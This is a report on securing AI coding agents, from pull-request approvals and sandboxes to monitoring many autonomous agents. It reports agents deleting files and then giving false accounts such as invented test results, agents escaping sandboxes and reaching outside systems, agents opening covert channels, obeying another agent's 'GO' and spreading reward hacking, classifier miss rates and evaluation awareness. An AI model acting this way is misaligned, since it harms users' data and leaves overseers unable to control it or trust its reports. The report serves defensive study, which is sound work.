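The team also needs a rule about who reviews the code. When a developer asks Copilot for a pull request, that developer's approval doesn't count towards the required number. But the upgrade's pull request comes from the team's own app, so GitHub may accept an approval from the developer who started the agent. Requiring two approvals ensures that someone else reads the code. The team can also require a named group to approve changes to particular files, a feature that GitHub (2025) added that November. For the upgrade, the people responsible for security would have to approve the new version in `requirements.txt`.

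Software must not be able to supply these approvals. OpenSSF's *actions_can_approve_pull_requests* warns that if workflows are allowed to approve pull requests, an attacker can write a workflow that approves their own change. GitHub's system for agents also offers optional outputs that approve a waiting workflow run or merge a pull request, but the upgrade doesn't need either of them.

The team should rehearse the upgrade on staging after the merge and before production. GitHub can require a successful deployment, for example to staging, before it allows a merge. Here, that setting would run unreviewed code with staging's credentials and undo much of the team's work to keep those credentials away from the agent.

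The deployment job then builds the merged code and releases it under its own identity. It doesn't need a stored deployment key if the cloud provider supports OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm a program's identity to another. GitHub confirms the job's identity, and the provider checks details such as the repository and workflow before it issues temporary credentials. The team can then delete the production key from the developer's configuration file, where the agent could have read it at the start.

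A separate identity prevents the agent from releasing code by itself, but it doesn't make the released code safer. A back door that passed both reviewers has the same access as the service, so the service should have a restricted database account and an allowlist for outgoing connections, much as the agent did. Releasing the upgrade to a small share of customers first can reveal crashes and unexpected traffic. If something goes wrong, the team can return to the previous version within minutes, but this won't undo changes to customer data or recover data that the new version has sent out.

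## Weighing the productivity cost against the safety gain

The library upgrade changes only a version number and a few lines of code, but it now involves a microVM, an allowlist, a broker and an export program. Whether these controls are worth the trouble depends on how much damage agents do without them, how much of that damage the controls prevent, and how much working time they take.

### Harm in 290 public reports

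Before building YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of misused files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blog posts and a public database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits that demonstrate an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

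Agents overwrote files in 44% of the 207 incidents and exploits, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42%. In one case, an agent trying to fix a missing header file removed the whole set of build tools. Where a report showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

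The agents' messages were little help in finding the damage. Of the reports that described the agent's reaction, 68% said it carried on as if nothing had happened, and 11% said it gave a false account, such as invented test results.

Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes in all 290 reports. Many reports have more than one.

| Cause | Reports | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose a wrong action, such as deleting files it should have renamed | 130 | A copy-on-write layer, which keeps the originals |
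| The model ignored an instruction, or the harness dropped it from a long prompt | 56 | A rule enforced outside the model, such as a read-only folder |
| Prompt injection | 21 | An allowlist, and a broker that keeps secrets out of the sandbox |
| A guardrail failed, for example because it covered the file tools but not the shell | 147 | A sandbox around everything the agent runs |
| A fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 | Path rules that the user can change during the task |
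| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 | A sandbox in which few actions need approval |
| The approval prompt didn't show what the command would do | 31 | A list of changed files to review before the commit |

Ordinary mistakes far outnumber attacks in these reports, so a team that plans only for attackers would miss most cases. But secret theft is probably underreported, since a leak seldom leaves any sign. In 8% of the reports where user awareness is known, the user did not notice the problem, and it became public only because security researchers described it.

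The reports can't show how often an agent session ends in harm, because nobody knows how many sessions they were drawn from. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Copilot for 28, but that may only be because Claude Code's users post more on GitHub. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a lost afternoon of work. The 49 exploits don't count as losses, because they only show what an attacker could do.

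Anthropic has the session counts that outsiders lack, but its published figures leave a similar gap. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Readers can't convert this into a rate for ordinary work without knowing what share of all sessions the systems flagged.

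### Why developers go without a sandbox

While designing SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Only 26 of the 68 (38.2%) currently ran their agents in a sandbox. Seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried.

Twenty-one of the 35 had never considered a sandbox and 11 didn't know of a good one, so inconvenience was not the main reason for not using one. Only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Nine thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. That view was more common among the seven who had given up, six of whom held it.

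The complaints from the 33 current and former users were more practical. Eight had trouble with ports and networking, and eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Only four complained of slowness, so the start-up times that sandbox developers publish may matter less than whether a developer's usual tools work. Nine current users reported no significant difficulties.

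Prasakis recruited respondents through personal contacts, a Zurich start-up community and Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in security. For these reasons, Prasakis expects the true share of sandbox users to be well below 38.2%. Because the survey included only seven former users, it provides better evidence of what annoys people than of how many are annoyed.

The complaints became the basis for the 23 tests of Mac sandboxes mentioned earlier.

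| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Setup and saved settings (9 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru, each | 5 | 3 | 4 |

None of the five notifies programs inside the sandbox when the developer edits a shared file on the host, so a development server that reloads after each edit may miss those changes. Prasakis tried a sixth tool, VibeBox, on two Macs and never got it to work. The tests check whether each feature exists and weight all features equally, so a team that never pastes screenshots into its agent can ignore part of SideKernel's lead in file sharing.

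### Failed tasks, extra tokens and waiting

Restrictions also make some tasks fail. Davidovich and colleagues found that seven of their 89 tasks were impossible under their strictest policy because they required something the policy forbade. On the other 82, the average success rate across twelve agents fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

The agents rarely gave up early. Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time, and most of the rest ended with a wrong solution. Even successful runs under the restrictions took 13% longer and used 26% more tokens than successful runs without them. The total cost per task rose by 16% to 167%, depending on the agent. In two tasks the researchers examined closely, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source after the usual installation failed.

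These productivity losses were concentrated in a minority of tasks. For 50 of the 82, the benchmark's reference solution still worked under the strict policy, and the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the other 32, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A team can check for this problem before starting an agent by running the project's normal build and tests inside the sandbox. If they fail, someone should fix the sandbox first, because the agent would otherwise spend time and tokens on the same problem.

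Terminal-Bench, the benchmark behind these figures, includes many jobs that install system software, so the loss on a library upgrade would probably be smaller. The harness also didn't tell the agents about the restrictions. An agent that knows it can't install system packages might waste less time trying, though the study didn't test this.

A sandbox can also make an agent repeat work. In the YoloFS tests, Codex averaged 1.8 tool calls on tasks where Claude Code averaged 1.0, because Codex often tried a command inside its sandbox, failed, asked the user and ran the command again outside.

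Maintenance is harder to measure, and no source gives the hours it takes per month. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", since somebody has to configure each new capability. For the upgrade, the regular work would include rebuilding the image, updating the allowlist and repairing the broker when a service changes its login. Ten developers who share one configuration can split that work, but a developer working alone has to do all of it.

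### How a boundary saves time

Without a boundary, developer environments usually ask the user to approve each risky action, which takes time and protects less than it appears to. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and in August it reported 97%. A rate that high doesn't by itself prove that users had stopped reading the prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, which suggests that they look harder at a plan than at a single command.

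More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers to use a coding agent in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Developers at work may do better, since the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, but the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

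Independent surveys also find that many developers approve actions without much thought. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a fifth approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts.

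Developers who carefully review an agent's code are not much more likely to review its actions closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. A careful code reviewer may therefore still approve a command that reads a secret, and reviewing the code would not reveal that the command had run.

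A sandbox makes most permission prompts unnecessary. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, prompts fell by 84%. Suppose the upgrade would otherwise produce 50 prompts and each takes five seconds to answer. Cutting them to eight saves three and a half minutes, plus any time the agent would have spent waiting while the developer was away. However, in simulations of approval fatigue, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were the important ones.

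### Letting a classifier approve

Claude Code's auto mode also removes most prompts, without changing what the agent can access. Its classifier, a second model, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the files the agent has read. The agent's arguments and any instructions planted in those files therefore don't reach it directly. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one rechecks them. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

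Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of overeager actions, but that figure comes from only 52 cases. Even if those were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the branch's history.

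In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection in that test came from the models themselves. Willison (2026) would "love to believe" that Anthropic has solved the problem, but wants more independent confirmation.

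The one independent test found much worse performance. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which a permitted target was close to a forbidden one. Auto mode blocked about 20% of the acceptable actions and let through 81% of those that went too far. Some of the actions that went too far never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without a check. The classifier still missed 70% of those that did reach it.

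The 17% and 81% figures are compatible. The 17% comes from actions that Anthropic's staff had refused or later recognized as harmful, and the 81% from tasks built to be hard to judge. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since Ji and colleagues tested it in the spring. Still, a team whose staging and production databases have similar names should expect results closer to those from the harder test.

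Showing such a classifier what a command does can improve it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an approver that receives a short report of a command's effects in a sandbox. In one case, auto mode had allowed a database update that also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough for the approver to block the update. The sandbox added about half a second per permitted command, or about 50 seconds for a task with 100 permitted commands.

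For the upgrade, auto mode is a useful addition inside the microVM because it might stop the agent from deleting its own test data, which the microVM would permit. But it's a poor substitute for removing the deployment key, and Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production.

### A break-even calculation

A set of controls pays for itself when the harm it prevents is worth more than its cost. In symbols, it pays when

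```
p × L × r  >  c
```

Here p is the chance of harm in one session without the controls, L is the loss if it happens, r is the share of that loss the controls prevent, and c is their cost per session minus any time they save. Small accidents and disasters have very different values of p and L, so it's best to calculate each separately and add the results.

The numbers below are invented. They describe a hobby project and a production team that have the same chances of trouble but would suffer very different losses from it.

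| | Hobby project | Production team |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident | 1 in 500 sessions, $50 | 1 in 500 sessions, $400 |
| Value of preventing 80% of that loss | $0.08 per session | $0.64 per session |
| Disaster | 1 in 1,000,000 sessions, $5,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 sessions, $5 million |
| Value of preventing 60% of that loss | $0.003 per session | $3.00 per session |
| Total value | About $0.08 | $3.64 |
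| Net cost of the controls | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Worth it? | No | Yes |

The hobbyist's dollar is the value of three minutes of fiddling at $20 an hour. At that rate, a built-in sandbox that takes ten seconds per session would cost less than six cents, so it would be worthwhile if it prevented as much harm. So for small projects, making a control easier to use can matter more than making it stronger.

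The production team's result depends almost entirely on the disaster. If its 20 developers each run ten sessions a day, 250 days a year, the team runs 50,000 sessions a year. The controls cost $100,000 a year and prevent about $32,000 in ordinary accidents. In about 19 years out of 20, there would be no disaster even without the controls, and the team would seem to have wasted $68,000, but over many years it would come out ahead by an average of $82,000 a year.

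The controls would break even at one disaster in about 2.2 million sessions, or one every 44 years at this pace. No team can measure a rate that low from its own experience, and the public reports don't give it. If disasters were five times rarer than in the table, the controls would cost more than they saved.

The average loss also doesn't reflect how large a loss a company can survive. A firm that a $5 million loss would bankrupt should pay more for protection than the average loss alone would justify, just as people do when they insure their houses. Some of the loss may fall on customers whose data leaks, so a team that counts only its own costs will spend too little. Sessions also aren't independent, because a malicious package can affect every agent that installs it on the same day.

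The sandbox's benefit also depends on what protections are already in place. If auto mode already stops 83% of ordinary accidents, adding a sandbox prevents about 11 cents' worth of them per session instead of 64, though the disaster figure might hardly change. The net cost depends on how developers currently handle prompts. A developer who answers every prompt would save three and a half minutes, worth nearly $6 at $100 an hour. That is more than the $2 the controls cost in the table, so this developer would gain from the sandbox even if no accident ever happened. A developer who has switched the prompts off would save no time but has the most to gain in safety.

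### When strict settings backfire

Users sometimes turn off controls that get in the way of their work, and so lose the protection. In some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, sandboxes blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. Some products then offered to rerun each failed command outside the sandbox, and the repeated offers led users to disable it. In another report, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

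Developers often bypass protections. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, often broad enough to let any Python or Node script run. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely.

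A weaker control that people keep on can therefore prevent more harm than a stronger one they turn off. Suppose a strict sandbox would prevent 95% of the harm, but 40% of developers disable it. If risk is spread evenly across developers, it prevents 57%. A looser sandbox that would prevent 80%, and that only 5% disable, prevents 76%. These numbers are also invented, and nobody seems to have measured experimentally how many developers switch off protection as it becomes stricter.

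Risk may be spread unevenly, which would make the strict sandbox look even worse. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than others did, for six of seven kinds of action. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. This is a reason to doubt that warnings alone will fix the problem, though it doesn't mean that learning about incidents makes people careless.

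The practical remedy is to loosen controls where they cause the most trouble and prevent the least harm. In the upgrade, the agent can edit the project freely because its copy is disposable, and it can have administrator rights inside the microVM, since neither permission helps it reach the deployment key. The developer also needs a quick way to approve a single address, because opening the whole internet after one failed download would remove far more protection than the failure justifies.

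### Defaults and choice

If protection is optional, many people who would accept it will never turn it on. Most of the survey respondents who had never used a sandbox hadn't considered one. At the time of the YoloFS study, sandboxes were on by default in Codex and Cursor and optional in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot. OpenCode had no sandbox.

People also tend to write poor rules for themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the tasks required. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results, rules that users wrote in advance blocked fewer of these seven actions than deciding each time or leaving the decision to a model. When people could set standing rules, they mostly chose "ask", so the agent kept prompting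 them. The tasks involved email, calendars and travel, so programmers might choose better rules for code.

Supporters of user choice can point out that developers and projects differ, so a single default will annoy many developers. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2%. The developer may also know things the vendor doesn't, such as whether the folder has a backup or whether the project needs a graphics processor the sandbox can't reach.

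But those differences describe what developers do, and the approval studies suggest that much of it is habit. The case for letting developers choose is strongest when they also bear the loss, as on a hobby project. On a production team, one developer's shortcut can expose customers and colleagues who had no say in it. The team should therefore set a minimum level of protection that individuals can't lower, and let them adjust the rest.

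Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making auto mode the standard setting, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. A repository's settings, which a stranger may have written, can't switch a user into auto mode or turn off permission checks. A company can set its own default for all its employees. Auto mode is probably safer than prompts that most people approve without reading, but its classifier still leaves the credentials on a developer's laptop within the agent's reach.

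For the upgrade, the team should make the sandbox the easiest way to start the agent. If the usual command opens the prepared microVM with the right tools and a working test database, avoiding the sandbox takes extra effort. Developers can then give the agent access to another folder or website for one task, and that access ends when the sandbox is deleted. A second person should approve anything that would let the agent reach production. The team should record each exception and each session run outside the sandbox, because frequent workarounds show which restriction to fix first.

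## Whether these designs hold for more autonomous agents

So far, one agent has worked on the library upgrade for about half an hour, and colleagues read its patch before anyone merges it. Suppose the upgrade goes well and the company wants it in all 500 of its services. By then, the agents may run on a stronger model and work for days without a break. There may be hundreds of them, writing more code than anyone can read. Some controls will work much better than others under these conditions.

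### More capable models

A stronger model weakens a control most when the control depends on complicated software or on a person noticing something.

| Control | What an agent needs to get past it | Effect of a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment key in the sandbox | Access to another system that has the key | Small, unless another control fails first |
| Token for one repository | A flaw in the code host | Small, since the code host's own engineers also look for flaws |
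| MicroVM, egress proxy and broker | A flaw in the software or its settings | Larger, because the agent finds flaws faster |
| Review of the patch | Harmful code that looks ordinary | Larger, because the agent writes more convincing code |

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through a shared service and reached Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, so passing a test doesn't guarantee that a team's own sandbox will hold.

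Models have improved since then. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, took over the hardest of AISI's simulated company networks in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Ordinary mistakes also do more damage when models are stronger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems during hacking exercises. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet.

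An agent can cause harm even when nobody has made a configuration error. In another exercise, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organizations. A stronger sandbox would not have helped, because the agent was using access it was supposed to have.

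The team should therefore keep the allowlist for the 500 upgrades as short as it was for one upgrade, no matter how well the agents perform. Before the agent starts, a small program in each sandbox can also try to reach a forbidden address and stop the run if the connection succeeds.

### How OpenAI responded

The July tests ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products, including the usual system prompts, harnesses and automatic reviewers. The monitors that read models' written reasoning didn't cover these tests either. In later experiments, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

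OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That probably overstates how much warning they would give of the next incident, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from this one.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first paused the use of its strongest models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. OpenAI then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

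Code written by a model now has to run in a stronger sandbox, and so does software that an agent could compromise with hostile output. In the library upgrade, this includes the export program, because it opens a patch from an untrusted agent. It should parse the patch in its own sandbox, separate from the process that holds the GitHub token.

OpenAI also redesigned its networks so that an agent that takes over one program or supporting service doesn't gain access to the internet or to other internal networks. For the upgrade, this is another reason to restrict which servers the package registry can contact. The firewall that enforces that restriction should have different administrator credentials from the registry, because otherwise one stolen password could give access to both.

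The third change is continuous testing. OpenAI, which also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced permanent privileges, is building automated attacks that use its own models to probe the boundaries. A smaller team could repeat the broker test's four forbidden requests every night. This would catch a rule someone had loosened by accident, but probably not a flaw that takes research to find.

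OpenAI's new monitoring uses small classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most severe alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under these targets, an agent could continue for up to an hour after detection. A pause at that point would be too late to stop the agent from sending out a password, which takes seconds, but it could cut short an intrusion that develops over days, as the one in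 July did.

The alert also has to reach someone who understands it. An OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how serious the agents' behaviour was. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules about who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

A team that rents its model can monitor the logs from the proxy and the broker, though it can't inspect the model's internal activity. It can also adopt a stricter rule than OpenAI's, because a library upgrade is rarely urgent. If an agent repeatedly requests forbidden addresses, a program outside the sandbox can pause the microVM immediately, and someone can investigate in the morning. Pausing it also preserves the memory and files an investigator would need.

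*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes similar changes that AISI made after its own incident. AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It was ready to resume most of the paused tests around the start of October.

### Longer runs

An ephemeral sandbox protects less the longer it exists. If a malicious package gets in on Monday and the run ends on Friday, the package can do damage for most of the week. The tokens still expire every hour, but a program renews them until the task ends. Approvals also become outdated. Anthropic points out that a tool on someone else's server can change its behaviour after the user approves it.

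Rate limits also lose much of their value when an agent runs for days. If the broker allows ten package downloads a minute, an agent can download at most 300 packages in half an hour but 43,200 in three days, which may be every package the company has. The broker therefore also needs a limit for the whole task.

The best remedy is to divide the work into short runs, one for each of the 500 services, each with a new sandbox, new tokens and a newly started agent. Only the patch and the test log are kept from each run. A single agent working for a week on all 500 might learn useful shortcuts, but a person can review those and then add them to the instructions.

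Some jobs can't be divided so neatly, and a long run gives an agent time to try increasingly strange solutions. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The hacking test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the July incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

A library upgrade can be impossible too, such as when another package in the service works only with the old version. The agent should have an acceptable way to report this, and a deadline after which the run ends regardless. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognizing a broken task or stopping safely.

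Long runs also require monitoring an agent's full sequence of actions, because each command may look harmless on its own. OpenAI added this monitoring after the July incident. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the Harvard researcher Stephen Casper is surprised that OpenAI wasn't already doing this and says it should be standard.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

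An attack that seldom works becomes a serious risk if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With p = 0.1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. With 1,000 attempts it is about 63%.

In the May 2026 figures from Anthropic mentioned earlier, prompt injection also succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one attempt, but only 5 to 6% of the time within 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 9.5% of the time, and an attacker who can adapt to earlier failures should, if anything, succeed more often.

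Rounding could explain the gap. If the true rate for a single attempt was 0.055%, the formula gives 5.4% after 100 attempts. The attempts also probably weren't independent. An attack may almost never work on some tasks but work more easily on others, and repeating it on a resistant task adds little chance of success.

Suppose 93% of tasks are immune and one attempt in 70 succeeds on the remaining 7%. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has succeeded on 5.3% of tasks, close to Anthropic's result. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker has succeeded on 7%, far below the 63% expected if attempts were independent. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the simple formula is unreliable for extending the measured figure to longer attacks.

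The same dependence can make matters worse for a company with many agents. If 500 agents use the same model and read the same migration guide, a planted instruction that works on one will probably work on many. The company may go for months without an incident and then have 200 in an afternoon. It should upgrade a few services first and examine the results before continuing, so that a planted instruction hijacks a few agents rather than hundreds.

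A fixed rule gives the same result however often an agent tests it. A proxy that correctly blocks an address will still block it on the thousandth request. But if the proxy has a flaw, an agent that finds it can exploit it every time, and longer runs give agents more time to search.

### Many agents working at once

Each agent in the upgrade can read only one repository, but 500 agents can together read all 500. If they can exchange information, their combined blast radius is much larger than that of any one agent. To limit this, the team can run 20 agents at a time and revoke each one's tokens when it finishes. At half an hour per agent, the job would take about 12.5 hours, so it could still finish overnight.

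Agents can communicate without a messaging tool if one can change something that another can observe, much like the leaks Lampson described in 1973. A build cache, for example, stores compiled code for other builds to reuse. If every agent can write to the cache, one can leave a note there for the others, or altered code that they then run. Shared memory, where agents save lessons for later sessions, carries text between them even more directly.

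OpenAI found rare cases in training where agents without communication tools discovered ways to communicate with each other. Often, one agent had left a note in an outside system as a reminder to itself, and others noticed it and realized they could reply. OpenAI believes this behavior came from training models to work together on other tasks.

For the upgrade, a trusted build job should fill the cache, and the agents should have read-only access to it. Each agent's own changes can go into a copy-on-write layer that is deleted with its sandbox. Some code will then compile several times, which costs money but removes an easy channel between agents. In the package registry, the broker already limits the agents to searches and downloads. The team probably can't remove every channel, because the agents still share a code host and hardware.

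Agents also tend to trust one another too much. In the July incident, one agent recognized that an action was unauthorized and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Some agents refused to join in.

A broker limits the damage from such messages because its decisions don't depend on what one agent has told another. The agent that received "GO" could send the forbidden request, but the broker would still refuse it. Approval from another agent should never give an agent more access.

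Splitting work between agents can improve safety if the messages between them are simple enough. Anthropic suggests having one agent read untrusted text and return only structured facts to the main agent. In the upgrade, these could be the names of renamed functions. But the main agent may trust these facts more than the original text because they came from another agent, so a program should check that each function name exists in the library before passing it on.

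Even a discussion among employees can reach agents. After the February 2026 exercise in which Claude stole credentials, Anthropic's staff shared the successful prompt on Slack. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the staff added a distinctive string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent read it.

Bad habits can spread between agents without an attacker. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail, and told them not to write code just to pass it. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated.

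On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

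Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. In a smaller experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them, while most of the other models often copied the cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the 44% figure is a poor estimate for ordinary work. The experiments still give good reason to test agents together as well as alone.

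Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record. The cheats they saw were nearly always marked as rejected. A team should therefore remove rejected patches from anything its agents read and keep copies where only people can see them.

Starting with a new agent also helps reduce cheating. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This supports giving each of the 500 services its own agent as well as its own sandbox.

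### Less human review

Code review becomes the bottleneck long before computing capacity does. Suppose each agent produces four patches a day, and two people each spend 15 minutes reading every patch. A person can perhaps read code carefully for four hours a day.

| Agents | Patches per day | Reviewer hours per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 200 | 100 | 25 |
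| 500 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 250 |

A company with only five reviewers could spend 30 minutes reading each patch if it ran five agents, three minutes if it ran 50, and 18 seconds if it ran 500. These figures rest on rough assumptions, and larger patches would need more time. Nobody can look for a back door in 18 seconds, so the second approval would become a formality even though nobody had decided to drop it.

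Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more, according to Anthropic. This kind of oversight can work well when someone is watching one agent, though Anthropic doubts that it will work for people who supervise many.

Reading a random sample of patches saves time but catches little. If reviewers read 5% of 2,000 patches and one patch contains a back door, they have at most a one in 20 chance of finding it. It is better to choose patches by what they affect. A person should always read patches that affect passwords, payments or customer data, even if that delays the rest.

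Because the 500 upgrades are similar, an engineer can write a short script that makes the changes listed in the migration guide, and two colleagues can review the script once. A program then compares each agent's patch with the script's output. If 450 patches match exactly, people need to read only the other 50, which takes 25 hours instead of 250. This wouldn't work for 500 unrelated features.

Other models can read far more transcripts than people can. While looking for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Reading those at one minute each would have taken people more than 150,000 hours. But a model can't find incidents in transcripts it isn't given. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had left out a set that turned out to contain a fourth incident.

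AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. An AI reviewer that works well this year may therefore miss more misbehavior next year, and the same could be true of Claude Code's approval classifier.

The controls that need no human attention hold up best. The export program can refuse forbidden files in 2,000 patches as reliably as in one, and the deployment job still has a separate identity. Releasing each service to a few customers first also becomes more useful, because it can reveal faults that hurried reviewers miss. None of these controls will reliably catch a well-hidden back door.

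### Whether newer models respect the boundary

If agents stopped trying to cross boundaries, weaknesses in the boundaries would matter less. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2, a version of Claude for vetted organizations, was less likely to leave its sandbox in controlled tests. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards against misuse. The 500 agents would still need a sound boundary, because a model that escapes less often may still escape.

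Mythos 5.2 may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic has published little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a real project.

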